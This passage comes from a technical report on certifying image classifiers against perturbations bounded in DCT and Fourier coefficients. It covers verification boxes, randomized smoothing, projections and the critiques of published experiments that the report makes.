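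Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen found a similar mismatch in verification. They enclose the set of attacks that change at most t pixels in a polytope whose volume approaches that of the set's convex hull as the number of pixels in the image grows. The worst case over the hull is the sum of the t largest single-pixel effects, while the worst case over the polytope is t times the largest one. The polytope's bound is weaker because of its sharp corners, which take up almost no volume. Computing the worst case over the hull made a complete verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks.

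Some researchers deliberately certify flat sets. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) finds the directions in which an image's 500 nearest neighbours in a dataset vary, and certifies an ellipsoid that extends only in those directions. On a smile classifier for celebrity photographs, it reports a certified accuracy of 86% at the largest noise level in its main comparison, compared with 45% for ordinary randomized smoothing.

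These two percentages refer to different sets of perturbations. Ordinary smoothing certifies a full l2 ball, while the ellipsoid has at most 500 dimensions and contains no pixel ball. The 86% is evidence of robustness to changes that resemble differences between real faces, but not to arbitrary pixel noise. The 45% is also a weak baseline, because at that noise level ordinary smoothing had collapsed to answering "no smile". Niazi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees concern natural variation rather than worst-case attacks.

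### How far a full box overshoots

When every coefficient can vary, the box contains a pixel ball, so certifying the box would in principle guarantee robustness to every pixel perturbation in that ball. But the box extends far beyond the ball, and the gap widens with image size.

| Channel, all coefficients free | Inscribed l-infinity radius | Enclosing l-infinity radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
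| 4 pixels in a row | 0.5e | 1.92e | 3.8 |
| 32 × 32 | 0.031e | 26.5e | 847 |
| 256 × 256 | 0.0039e | 208e | 53,000 |

To cover an l-infinity ball of radius 1/255 in a 32-by-32 channel, e must be 32/255, or about 0.125. The enclosing radius of that box is 26.46 × 0.125, or about 3.3. Pixel values run only from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so most of the box consists of arrays that are not images.

The proof can still fail when pixels are clipped to the valid range. Each cosine pattern has magnitude below 0.0625 at every pixel, so changing two pixels by up to one unit each changes every coefficient by less than 0.125. The box therefore contains every valid image that differs from the original in at most two pixels. A network may well be robust to a change of one brightness step per pixel and still fail on some of these images. A box that covers a ball of radius 8/255 must contain every valid image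 that differs in up to sixteen pixels.

Unequal limits help only slightly. The smallest coefficient box that contains the ball limits each coefficient to ρ times the sum of the absolute values in its row of F. For ρ = 1/255 in a 32-by-32 channel, every pixel can still change by 701 brightness steps within that box, compared with 847 for equal limits.

If a full box is calibrated so that its enclosing ball has radius 8/255, then e = 0.0012 and the inscribed radius is about 0.009/255. A proof over that box covers independent pixel changes of less than a hundredth of one brightness step.

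The Fourier transform has the same problem. If each coefficient of an unscaled inverse DFT may change by up to e in modulus, the largest l-infinity ball inside the resulting set of pixel perturbations has radius e, and the smallest one containing the set has radius D·e, where D is the number of pixels. For a 32-by-32 channel, the ratio between the two radii is 1,024.

For l2 guarantees the loss is smaller, since the ratio between the enclosing and inscribed radii is √D, or 32. It can also be avoided, because limiting the l2 length of the whole coefficient vector, with every coefficient allowed to vary, gives exactly the pixel l2 ball. There is no equivalent for l-infinity, so a user who wants an l-infinity pixel guarantee should certify the pixel ball directly.

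### Discarding the other coefficients

A user who wants to keep a small mask can regain a pixel guarantee by changing the classifier. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) certifies classifiers that first project the input onto a few directions and ignore the rest. Changes along the ignored directions do not affect the classifier's output, so the certified region is a low-dimensional ball plus every possible change in those directions, and it is no longer flat.

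The same idea works with a DCT box if a filter in front of the network sets every coefficient outside the mask to zero. A proof that the filtered classifier withstands changes of up to e in each retained coefficient then holds however much the other coefficients change. If the mask includes the zero frequency, the certified set contains the l2 ball of radius e and the l-infinity ball of radius e/√D, the same radii as when the mask includes every coefficient.

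With nine retained coefficients, e must again be 32/255 to cover a pixel ball of radius 1/255. But the verifier's worst case is far milder, because after filtering no pixel can move by more than 14.6 brightness steps, compared with 847 for the full box.

However, the network then receives only nine numbers per channel, which is so little detail that it could hardly tell a cat from a dog. Retaining the lowest 16 by 16 frequencies would keep more of the picture but raise the reach to 406 steps. The certificate also applies only to the filtered classifier, so the deployed system must keep the filter.

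### Adding pixel noise to the set

The more flexible fix is to keep the classifier unchanged and certify the combined set x + F_M^T c + r, where c is the change in coefficients and r is pixel noise of at most ρ per pixel. This set contains both the l-infinity ball of radius ρ (when c = 0) and the original coefficient box (when r = 0), so one proof covers both kinds of perturbation and all combinations of the two.

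If the mask excludes at least one coefficient, the inscribed l-infinity radius of the combined set is exactly ρ, because only the noise extends the set along an excluded pattern. The enclosing radius is K·e + ρ, where K is the enclosing radius of the coefficient box per unit of e. For nine free coefficients in a 32-by-32 channel, setting e to 0.060 and ρ to 1/255 gives an enclosing radius of 8/255. A proof over the pixel ball of radius 8/255 would therefore cover the combined set, which itself contains the pixel ball of radius 1/255. The full coefficient box needs a reach of 847 steps to guarantee robustness over that same 1/255 ball.

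Certifying the coefficients and the noise separately is weaker than certifying them together. In the four-pixel example with two free coefficients, let e = 0.1 and ρ = 0.02. The coefficients alone can lower the margin of 0.1 by at most 0.077, and the noise alone by at most 0.08, so each part has a certificate. Together they can lower it by 0.157, which is enough to change the prediction.

Two separate certificates cover slightly more than their two sets when the classifier is affine, meaning its scores are linear functions of the pixels plus constants. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* notes that guarantees for an l1 ball and an l-infinity ball then extend to the convex hull of their union. In the example, the hull contains mixtures such as half a permitted coefficient change plus half a permitted noise pattern, but not the two at full strength. Deep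 networks are not affine over large regions, so this extension may fail for them.

Proving robustness over the combined set is never easier than proving it over the pixel ball alone. A network that fails at 1/255 fails on every combined set with ρ = 1/255, whatever the mask. The combined set suits a user who expects both a smooth change in lighting and some sensor noise in the same photograph.

### What VeriDou tested

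In VeriDou, the tool in which Duong and colleagues combine blur with pixel noise, the prepended layer computes

x + W z + r,

where z holds changes to the entries of a filter kernel and r holds the pixel noise. Each column of W is a shifted copy of the image, because a kernel with a single 1 in it merely shifts the picture. A 9-by-9 kernel thus adds up to 81 inputs to the one input per noisy pixel.

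The layer adds noise after the blur, as a camera sensor does. For true averaging filters, it also covers noise added before the blur. Averaging cannot make noise bounded by ρ exceed ρ, so the blurred noise is also a permitted value of r.

Duong and colleagues ran 14,340 verification problems on five benchmarks from verification competitions, whose networks have between 784 and 9,408 inputs. They compared noise alone, a fixed kernel with one strength parameter, a kernel with independently varying entries, and that free kernel combined with noise. The noise radius in the main set-up was 0.04, or about 10/255, and the noise applied to either all the pixels or half of them.

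Only the version with noise on every pixel guarantees robustness within a ball in pixel space. With half of an MNIST image's 784 pixels held fixed, the certified set has at most 392 + 81 = 473 dimensions, so it contains no pixel-space ball of positive radius.

The combined sets produced counterexamples in 65% to 99% of cases on four of the five benchmarks, and in 24% of cases on Oval21, whose networks were robustly trained. Noise alone produced counterexamples in 0% to 20% of cases.

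This contrast may exaggerate the effect of combining the two, because the figures for noise alone match those in a separate ablation where the noise radius was 0.01, a quarter of the radius in the main set-up. The ablation is a cleaner comparison because it changes one thing at a time. The table shows the percentage of problems with a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.01, kernel change 0.1 | Noise 0.04, kernel change 0.1 |
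|---|---|---|---|
| Oval21 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| MNIST-FC | 5 | 21 | 33 |
| Sri-ResNet-A | 20 | 49 | 61 |
| CIFAR100 | 0 | 85 | 88 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 70 | 75 |

With the noise radius fixed at 0.01, most of the increase comes from letting the kernel vary. These rows also follow the inclusion rule, because each set contains the one to its left and therefore keeps all of its counterexamples.

### Timeouts, similarity and stray kernels

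Duong and colleagues stopped each run after 30 seconds, which left some problems undecided. For motion blur at 0 degrees, alpha-beta-CROWN gave these results on 300 problems:

| Perturbation set | Proofs | Counterexamples | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel, varying strength | 169 | 73 | 58 |
| Free kernel entries | 135 | 120 | 45 |
| Free entries, noise on half the pixels | 75 | 163 | 62 |
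| Free entries, noise on all pixels | 50 | 206 | 44 |

In their supplement, Duong and colleagues summarise the first and last rows as a drop in robustness accuracy from 56.3% to 16.7%. These are the shares of cases proved robust, so the true shares may be higher. But a longer time limit could not remove the gap, because even if all 44 timeouts in the last row were robust, its share would reach only 31.3%.

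Timeouts matter much more for the tests with arbitrary kernels. In one group of 300 problems, alpha-beta-CROWN produced 132 proofs, 81 counterexamples and 87 timeouts when 20% of the kernel entries could vary. When all the entries could vary, it produced 74 proofs, 58 counterexamples and 168 timeouts. If the larger kernel sets contain the smaller ones, at least as many problems must have counterexamples as before, so it found fewer only because more runs timed out.

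For the headline percentages, Duong and colleagues counted only counterexamples with an LPIPS distance of at most 0.4 from the original. LPIPS estimates how different two images look by comparing a neural network's internal responses to them. This filter excludes grossly distorted images and can only lower the percentages. A verifier stops at the first counterexample it finds, so if that one exceeds the limit, the case is not counted even if a more similar counterexample exists. The filter does not affect the proofs, which must still cover every image in the set, including those that look nothing like the original.

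Kernel entries that vary independently need not add up to 1. If each of the 25 entries of a 5-by-5 kernel can rise by 0.1, their sum can rise from 1 to 3.5, which would make a plain grey area 3.5 times as bright. A proof may then fail because of brightening that no blur could cause.

Duong and colleagues also prove that free kernels include every fixed kernel at every strength, so a robustness proof for free kernels would also cover fixed kernels. However, they choose the required kernel values in their proof without checking them against the limits on each entry. In a 5-by-5 motion blur at full strength, the centre entry must fall from 1 to 0.2, a change of −0.8. The limits printed with their motion-blur example run from 0 to 0.2, which excludes that change. Before relying on the inclusion, a user must confirm that the chosen limits contain the whole range of the fixed blur.

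## How does randomized smoothing carry guarantees between bases?

Randomized smoothing certifies a network's majority vote over noisy copies of an image within an l2 ball. It needs only the network's predictions on those copies, whereas bound propagation has to track bounds through every layer and becomes slow or loose on large networks. An orthonormal transform preserves l2 distances, so the same certificate holds for pixels and DCT coefficients. Converting the ball into a box, which limits each coefficient separately, loses part of the guarantee. The amount lost depends on how the classifier processes the image before voting.

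### How a vote yields a radius

The standard version comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Start with any classifier f, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give to x + ε, where ε adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. If f gives the top class with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then g returns that class for every image within l2 distance

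R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.977, the radius is 0.5. (The formula assumes that a single rival class receives all the remaining probability. A tighter limit on the rival gives a larger radius.)

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst possible base classifier. An attacker's change δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy images by δ. Among all base classifiers that give the top class with probability p before the shift, the one that loses most has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier only movement along δ matters, and the probability after the shift is

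Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). Since such a classifier can exist, nobody can certify a larger ball from p alone.

For a neural network, p has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to compute a lower confidence limit on p. If the limit is one half or less, the procedure abstains. It has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which g is not robust. The number of samples also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on p is 0.99993, so R cannot exceed 3.81σ. If the limit were computed from 100 copies, the cap would be 1.50σ.

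This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. On a sample of 500 photographs, g was both correct and certified for 49% at radius 0.5 and, with more noise, for 12% at radius 3.0. No other certified defence worked on full-size ImageNet images at the time.

### One ball in two bases

Apply the DCT to the noise. Each entry of Fε is a weighted sum of Gaussian values, so Fε is Gaussian too, and its covariance is

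F(σ²I)F^T = σ²FF^T = σ²I.

The noise on the coefficients is therefore independent, with the same σ as the noise on the pixels. f receives the same distribution of images, and so p is the same, whether we add noise to the pixels or add it to the coefficients and transform back. F preserves the length of the attacker's change, so the pixel certificate of radius R is also a coefficient certificate of radius R.

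The same certificate also covers any box that fits inside the ball. The corners of a box with d free coefficients lie at distance e√d from its centre, so the box fits if e is below R/√d. The table applies this bound to a 32-by-32 colour image with R = 0.5. The last column repeats the values of e that give each channel's box an enclosing l-infinity radius of 8/255.

| Free coefficients per channel | Total d | e covered by R = 0.5 | e calibrated to 8/255 |
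|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.289 | 1.004 |
| 9 | 27 | 0.096 | 0.0688 |
| 25 | 75 | 0.058 | 0.0230 |
| 49 | 147 | 0.041 | 0.0115 |
| 1,024 | 3,072 | 0.0090 | 0.0012 |

So an ordinary smoothing certificate of radius 0.5 covers every calibrated box in the table except the one that only shifts brightness. It needs no encoding layer or mask, but it holds only for the voting classifier.

### Dividing by the infinity-to-2 norm

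The divisor is √3072, or about 55.4, when every coefficient is free to change. Awasthi and colleagues reduce it in their 2020 paper on low-rank representations, which appears to give the first certificates of l-infinity robustness in the DCT basis. To motivate limiting the change to each coefficient, they altered randomly chosen DCT coefficients of CIFAR-10 images while keeping the pixel change within 0.09. The change was plainly visible when it was all on one coefficient and harder to see when it was spread over many.

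The classifier discards part of the image before taking a vote. Let u be the image's coefficients and Π an orthogonal projection, a matrix that keeps the part of u lying in a chosen subspace and deletes the rest. Applying Π a second time changes nothing, so Π² = Π. The network receives only projected images, so g(u) = g(Πu) for every u.

Suppose smoothing certifies g at u with l2 radius R, and an attacker adds a change c with every |c_k| at most e. The guarantee for the box of all such changes follows in three steps.

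1. The changes c and Πc look identical to the classifier, because Π(u + c) = Πu + Πc = Π(u + Πc). So g(u + c) = g(u + Πc).
2. The l2 length of Πc is at most e · N, where N is the greatest length that Πv can have when every entry of v lies between −1 and 1.
3. If e · N is below R, the smoothing certificate covers u + Πc, so g also keeps its prediction at u + c.

N is the infinity-to-2 operator norm of Π, which is the largest 2-norm of Πv over vectors v with entries between −1 and 1. The certified box has e = R/N. Without a projection, the maximum occurs when every entry of v is 1 or −1, so N is the square root of the number of coefficients. For a projection onto r dimensions, N lies between √r and that value.

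With four pixels and a projection that keeps the first two DCT coefficients, N falls from 2 to 1.41, but this improvement depends on the basis. In pixel space, the same projection leaves (1, 1, 1, 1), a vector of length 2, unchanged, so its infinity-to-2 norm is still 2. The norm equals the largest sum of absolute entries among the unit-length vectors in the subspace. A uniform grey image of unit length has one nonzero DCT coefficient, which gives a sum of 1, but its four pixel values of 0.5 add up to 2. Projections therefore help when the images they retain are sparse in the basis where the attacker's limits apply.

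### Why the norm is hard to compute

The square of N is the maximum of v^TΠv over the cube of vectors with entries between −1 and 1. The maximum lies at a corner, but the cube has 2^1024 corners for one 32-by-32 channel, and the problem is NP-hard in general. To be sound, a certificate must divide R by an upper bound on N. A search that climbs from corner to corner may stop too early and return a value below N, and dividing R by that value would overstate the certified box.

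Awasthi and colleagues compute an upper bound on N using a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices. Let X be the matrix with entries X_ij = v_i v_j. Then v^TΠv is the sum of Π_ij X_ij, which is linear in X. Every such X has rank one, has diagonal entries of at most 1, and is positive semidefinite, meaning that w^TXw is never negative. Dropping the rank-one condition makes the problem convex. It also admits more matrices, so the maximum cannot fall. It rises by a factor of at most π/2, by a classical result, so the resulting bound on N is at most about 25% too high.

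Anyone can check a bound of this kind. Suppose someone supplies non-negative numbers y_i such that diag(y) − Π is positive semidefinite. Then, for every v in the cube,

v^TΠv ≤ Σ y_i v_i² ≤ Σ y_i,

so N² is at most the sum of the y_i.

General-purpose solvers are slow when X has 1,024 rows and columns. Awasthi and colleagues instead search for good y_i with a multiplicative-weights algorithm:

1. Give each of the n coefficients a weight α_i = 1.
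2. Divide row i and column i of Π by √α_i, for every i, and find the largest eigenvalue λ of the result. The numbers y_i = λα_i pass the check above, so N² is at most nλ.
3. Rescale the corresponding eigenvector into a candidate v. Wherever v_i² exceeds 1, the candidate breaks the limit on that coefficient, so raise α_i by an exponential factor. Lower α_i where v_i² is below 1.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to n, and repeat. Keep the lowest bound found.

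The algorithm also mixes a small constant into the weights to keep them from getting too close to zero. In the first round λ is 1, so the bound on N is √n, the same as without the projection. In the four-coefficient example, the candidate can have squared entries (2, 2, 0, 0). Weight then moves to the first two coefficients, and the bound on N² falls from 4 towards the exact value of 2. Every round yields a valid bound, so a user can stop after any round. Awasthi and colleagues prove that the bound comes within a factor 1 + δ of the semidefinite optimum after a number of rounds proportional to n log n/δ³.

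### The CIFAR-10 figures

Awasthi and colleagues look for a projection that keeps most of the image and has a small N. They start with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of images varies most, and add directions from sparse PCA, which favours vectors with few nonzero entries. They project each colour channel, which has 1,024 dimensions, onto a 200-dimensional subspace. The algorithm bounds N by 17.45 for red, 17.51 for green and 17.39 for blue. Because the channels do not interact, the bound for the whole image is the square root of the sum of the squares of these bounds, which is 30.22, compared with 55.42 without a projection. The relative reconstruction error is at most 0.0345.

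An l2 radius of 0.5 therefore certifies a change of up to 0.0165 in every DCT coefficient, instead of 0.0090.

The projection has 600 dimensions in total, so N is at least √600, or about 24.5. A plain filter that keeps 200 fixed DCT coefficients per channel reaches that minimum without a semidefinite program and would raise e to 0.0204. The learned projection can lose less of the image by adapting to the dataset, but the published comparison is with smoothing that uses no projection, so it doesn't show how much the learning contributes.

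Projecting also lets the classifier tolerate more noise. Noise in 200 dimensions has a typical length of σ√200 instead of σ√1024, so σ could be 2.26 times as large for the same length. Awasthi and colleagues got their best results with half that factor, which makes σ 13% larger. Across a range of training settings, their ResNet-32 networks had higher certified accuracy in the DCT basis than networks trained with an earlier method that combines smoothing with adversarial training.

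They also used plain PCA projections to certify ordinary l2 balls. Among CIFAR-10 classifiers with a certified accuracy of at least 35% at radius 1.0, theirs reached about 65% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with about 50% for the earlier method. At very small radii the earlier method did better, because the projection discards some useful detail.

### The same projection on pixels

Awasthi and colleagues train on pixels, so they need a version of Π that acts on pixels. They write it as OΠ, where O is the DCT matrix (F in this report). This product projects the pixel values as if they were coefficients, then applies the DCT.

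The correct form follows from the definitions. Let f(x) = g(Fx) be the classifier on pixels. Since g(u) = g(Πu),

f(x) = g(ΠFx) = f(F^TΠFx).

The projection on pixels is therefore P = F^TΠF, which transforms the image, projects the coefficients and transforms back. It satisfies P² = P, as a projection must, because P² = F^TΠFF^TΠF = F^TΠF. The product FΠ generally does not satisfy this condition. In the four-pixel example, FΠ turns the uniform grey image (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) into (0.5, 0.462, 0, −0.191), whereas P leaves it unchanged.

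This may be only a notation error, and it does not affect the norm bounds, which concern Π itself. But a reimplementation should use P in the network and the norm of Π in the certificate. Using the norm of P in the certificate could eliminate the whole gain, because that norm is 55.42 whenever P preserves uniform images in all three channels.

### Converting twice

A full certified DCT box guarantees robustness within the largest l-infinity pixel ball it contains. That ball has radius e/√D, with D = 1,024 for each channel. For e = 0.0165, the radius is 0.0005, about an eighth of one brightness step.

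For the same classifier, converting the original l2 radius directly gives a pixel bound 17 times as large. Dividing 0.5 by 55.42 certifies every pixel change of up to 0.0090, or 2.3 brightness steps. Going through the cosine basis gives a smaller bound because it first fits a cube with edges along the cosine patterns inside the l2 ball, then fits a much smaller cube with edges along the pixel axes inside the first cube. Anyone who publishes such a certificate should therefore include the l2 radius so that others can convert it directly.

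### Restricting the attacker or the classifier

Calling a classifier robust at low frequencies can mean either that it is robust to an attacker who may change only low frequencies or that it uses only low frequencies. Smoothing can certify robustness in either sense, depending on where the noise is added.

| Construction | What the network receives | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | the image with noise at all frequencies | any change of l2 length below R |
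| Mask | the image with noise at the permitted frequencies only | changes of length below R at the permitted frequencies, and none elsewhere |
| Projection | only the retained frequencies, with noise | changes of length below R at the retained frequencies, and any change elsewhere |

A mask leaves the picture's other frequencies intact, so both the network and an attacker can use fine detail. A projection deletes that detail, so an attacker can't use it.

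The deletion can have surprisingly little effect on accuracy. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* keeps 450 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 principal components and reports 85.8% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 87.8% for ordinary smoothing. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, keeping 150 components gives 91.4%, compared with 92.6%. The certified radii in the projected space resemble those of ordinary smoothing.

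The paper also shows why the ignored directions matter by confining an attack on CIFAR-10 to the components that account for the last 1% of the dataset's variance. With a pixel limit about four times as large, this attack fooled an ordinary network roughly as often as an unrestricted attack did, and a person could still easily classify the altered images. Networks therefore respond to directions that contain almost none of the picture, and a certificate whose mask excludes those directions would not cover the attack.

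The paper mainly compares certified regions by volume. Its median region on CIFAR-10 is 1,202 orders of magnitude larger than that of ordinary smoothing, which is a factor of about 2.5 per dimension in 3,072 dimensions.

The argument works only if the projection is fixed in advance. An earlier defence kept only each image's k largest DCT coefficients. Changing the image can then change which coefficients are kept, so the identity Π(u + c) = Πu + Πc no longer holds. Adaptive attacks that changed a few pixels later broke this defence.

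*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reduces the number of dimensions without discarding any pixels. It splits the image into two non-overlapping sub-images, smooths a classifier on each, and combines the two results into one l2 radius for the whole image.

### Different noise at different frequencies

Masks and projections are the two extremes of a more general construction. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* that a smoothing certificate carries over when any invertible linear map A is applied to the noise. If the original noise η has certified radius R, the certificate for Aη covers every change δ for which A⁻¹δ has length at most R.

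To apply this to the DCT, give coefficient k Gaussian noise with its own standard deviation s_k. The certificate then covers all coefficient changes with

Σ (c_k/s_k)² ≤ R², where R = Φ⁻¹(p).

This region is an ellipsoid whose half-axis along pattern k is s_k · R. As s_k shrinks to zero, the ellipsoid becomes flat in that direction, as with a mask. As s_k grows without limit, noise overwhelms the frequency and the classifier can't use it, as with a projection. The theorem requires an invertible map, so s_k must be positive and finite.

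Hong and colleagues add independent noise to each pixel in their experiments because a full matrix for ImageNet would have 150,528 rows and columns. A fixed transform would avoid this problem, since a user would store only one scale per frequency and compute the rest with a fast DCT.

Smoothing is unsuitable for some boxes even with unequal noise. One example is the JPEG box for a 32-by-32 greyscale image, with noise on each coefficient proportional to its limit. The corners of the box fit inside the ellipsoid only if the noise is at least 32/R times the limits. Even at the sampling cap of R = 3.81, that factor is 8.4, so the noise on a typical pixel is about 280 brightness steps. Most of the noise is at high frequencies, so a classifier could tolerate it only by relying on the lowest ones.

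Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, vary the noise by image region instead of by frequency. They study models with many outputs, such as segmentation networks, which label every pixel. Each output gets less noise on the regions most relevant to it. An attacker must use the same perturbation against all the outputs, so certifying them jointly can certify more of them than certifying each one separately.

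Fitting the noise to each image can invalidate the certificate, because a certificate at x applies only to the classifier that uses x's noise. If the deployed system chooses new noise for the attacker's image, it runs a different classifier there. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* raises this objection to ANCER, the method of Eiras and colleagues, when ANCER runs without a memory of earlier inputs. With the memory, the certificates are consistent, but predictions depend on the order in which images arrive.

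The same problem limits the newest method of this kind, from November 2026. Niazi and colleagues certify ellipsoids that follow the variation among an image's nearest neighbours. They rescale the directions so that the noise has equal variance in each and the standard formula applies, and they hold the noise covariance fixed at its value for the original image x. They guarantee that an altered image z gets the same class as x if the system smooths z with x's noise. But a system that receives only z would naturally base the noise on z's own neighbours, and the guarantee does not cover that prediction. Noise scales set once per frequency for all images do not have this problem.

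Their comparison with ordinary smoothing has a further weakness. On the smile classifier, the two methods give nearly equal results at σ = 0.02 and very different ones at larger values, but equal values of σ do not imply equal amounts of noise. In ordinary smoothing, σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel, while in their method it multiplies the spread among neighbouring photographs.

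### Coefficients of a warp

Smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so the coefficients do not have to affect the image linearly. *DeformRS* (2021) uses the DCT to describe how far each pixel moves, not how much its brightness changes. It builds smooth warps from a few cosine patterns, adds noise to the patterns' coefficients, and certifies an l2 radius on those coefficients.

For brightness changes, adding the attacker's coefficients and then the noise gives the same image as adding their sum. Warping an image twice generally differs from warping it once by the sum, partly because each warp interpolates between pixels. The certificate for warps therefore applies to noise added to the attacker's coefficients, which is not quite the same as a system adding its own noise to an already warped image.

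### Point clouds and the graph Fourier transform

*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, AAAI 2026) applies frequency-based certificates to point clouds, which are sets of points on the surface of a three-dimensional object. Its method, FreqCert, uses a majority vote but no Gaussian noise.

Points in space do not form a regular grid, so the DCT does not apply. FreqCert connects each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and gives more weight to links between closer points. The basis vectors are the eigenvectors of the resulting graph's Laplacian matrix. Those with small eigenvalues vary slowly over the shape, like low-frequency cosines. FreqCert finds the frequency at which each point responds most strongly, draws 32 overlapping subsets from different frequency bands, classifies each subset, and takes the majority vote.

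Zhou and colleagues report nonzero certified accuracy up to an l2 radius of 0.12 on ModelNet40, a dataset of computer-designed objects, while ordinary smoothing certified nothing beyond 0.02. However, there are strong reasons to doubt the 0.12 figure.

The main problem is that their radius depends on how firmly points belong to their bands, on the graph's eigenvalues and on the overlap between subsets, but not on how sensitive the base classifier is to small movements. When an attacker moves every point slightly, every subset changes, even if each point stays in its band. A network that is sensitive to such movements can then change its vote on every subset. Majority voting gives a simple guarantee when an attacker adds or removes a few points, because most subsets remain unchanged, but this reasoning fails when all the points move.

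The two published formulas also conflict. One gives a radius within which no subset changes, and Zhou and colleagues state that this radius cannot be improved. The other gives a radius within which up to p points may switch bands. The two should agree at p = 0, but with the paper's 128 frequencies, the second radius is 64 times the first.

The baseline was also weak. Zhou and colleagues ran ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.5. If its certified radius never exceeded 0.02, then by Cohen and colleagues' formula the lower bound on the top class's probability never exceeded about 52%. The base network could barely recognise the objects under that much noise, so the comparison is little evidence of how ordinary smoothing would perform with a better σ.

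## What have experiments with frequency-domain verification and training found?

Most of the experimental evidence on verifying networks against perturbations with bounded frequency coefficients comes from one workshop paper by Hanspal and colleagues at the 2025 Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision. They measured how much a verifier could prove about networks trained in different ways, then built the coefficient bounds into training.

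### Networks, bounds and attacks

All the networks used CNN7, a common architecture in work on certified training. It has about 62,000 ReLUs and consists of five convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters, a fully connected layer of 512 units, and an output layer with ten scores, one for each class in the dataset. One of the datasets was CODaN, which contains photographs of common objects taken by day and by night.

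Hanspal and colleagues trained one network normally, with random flips and small colour changes. They trained another on pixel attacks of up to 8/255, and a third with IBP over all pixel perturbations up to that size.

The experiments used coefficient bounds calibrated to pixel radii of 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255. The encoding layer sat in front of each network, and auto_LiRPA computed the certificates.

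For comparison, Hanspal and colleagues attacked the same coefficient boxes with projected gradient descent. Each of the 20 steps moves every free coefficient by a fifth of its bound in the direction that raises the loss, then returns any coefficient outside the box to its edge. Because the attack changes coefficients rather than pixels, it stays exactly within the mask and avoids the leakage that Maiya and colleagues noted in pixel attacks. They also tried a low-frequency backdoor attack, but Hanspal and colleagues left it out of their results because it was weaker.

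Verified accuracy is a lower limit on the share of images that are robust, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit. Hanspal and colleagues report that verified accuracy was always the lower of the two, as it must be with any sound verifier. This ordering is a useful check on their code but adds no new information about the networks. Accuracy under attack may also overstate robustness. Maiya and colleagues warn that a hand-picked step size is not always the best one for this kind of attack, which can distort measurements of robustness.

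### What the verifier could prove

In the DCT version of the experiment, Hanspal and colleagues used masks that let 1, 9, 25 or 49 coefficients change, with e set to match a pixel radius of about 8/255. They plot the accuracies and describe them in the text. For all three training methods, the verifier could prove non-trivial robustness when the specification allowed only low-frequency changes.

One possible explanation is that many convolutional filters in the network's first layer respond to differences between nearby pixels, which a slow wave hardly changes. For example, suppose a filter subtracts one pixel from another two places away. If every pixel can change independently by 8 brightness steps, the filter's output can change by 16. If the only change is a wave of height 8 that completes one cycle across 32 pixels, the output can change by at most 3.1, and a uniform shift in brightness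 does not change it at all. The first ReLUs then receive narrow input ranges, which keeps the verifier's approximation errors small. This holds for any such filter, regardless of how the network learned it.

The normally trained network was also trained on brightness changes. Its augmentation multiplied brightness by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.15, which can darken a mid-grey pixel by up to 13 steps or brighten it by up to 19. The box with one free coefficient allows a uniform shift of only 8 steps. Multiplying brightness is not the same as adding to it, but the augmentation was close to the perturbation under test.

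It would be a mistake to conclude that certification must fail for every wider mask. The calibrated DCT box lies inside the pixel ball of radius 8/255, so any image certified over that ball is robust over the box, whatever the mask. IBP can even reproduce the proof through the encoding layer, because narrower input intervals never give it wider output intervals. The network trained with IBP on pixels therefore has a minimum level of robustness that no choice of mask can remove. (The Fourier boxes can stick out of the ball slightly, so this argument doesn't fully carry over to them.)

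The experiment also doesn't control for the number of coefficients. The 49 lowest frequencies make up less than 5% of the coefficients in a 32-by-32 image. The DCT result shows that small low-frequency boxes are easier to certify than pixel balls. It doesn't show that low frequencies are easier to certify than high ones, because the experiment has no equally large masks at other frequencies, like those in Sharma, Ding and Brubaker's attack experiments.

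The position of the mask is also slightly unclear. In the description of the DCT graphs, the free coefficients are the central one and those around it. That fits a centred Fourier plot, but a DCT array has its lowest frequency in a corner. If someone reused the Fourier mask on a 32-by-32 image, a block of nine would free frequencies 0, 1 and 31 in each direction. In the DFT, frequency 31 is the same slow wave as frequency 1 with its direction reversed, but in the DCT it is the highest frequency.

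### One axis, two changes

The graphs show accuracy against the number of free coefficients at a fixed pixel radius, so increasing that number both enlarges the mask and shrinks e. At a radius of 8/255, a single free Fourier coefficient can change by 8 brightness steps, but with 49 free, the real and imaginary parts of each can change by only 0.16 of a step.

Two linear classifiers for a 32-by-32 greyscale image show how much this matters. The first classifier's margin changes by 1 for each unit change in any DCT coefficient. The second's margin depends only on the zero-frequency coefficient, which sets the average brightness. The table gives the largest possible drop in each margin.

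| Free coefficients | Equal sensitivity, pixel radius 8/255 | Brightness only, pixel radius 8/255 | Equal sensitivity, e fixed at 0.0115 |
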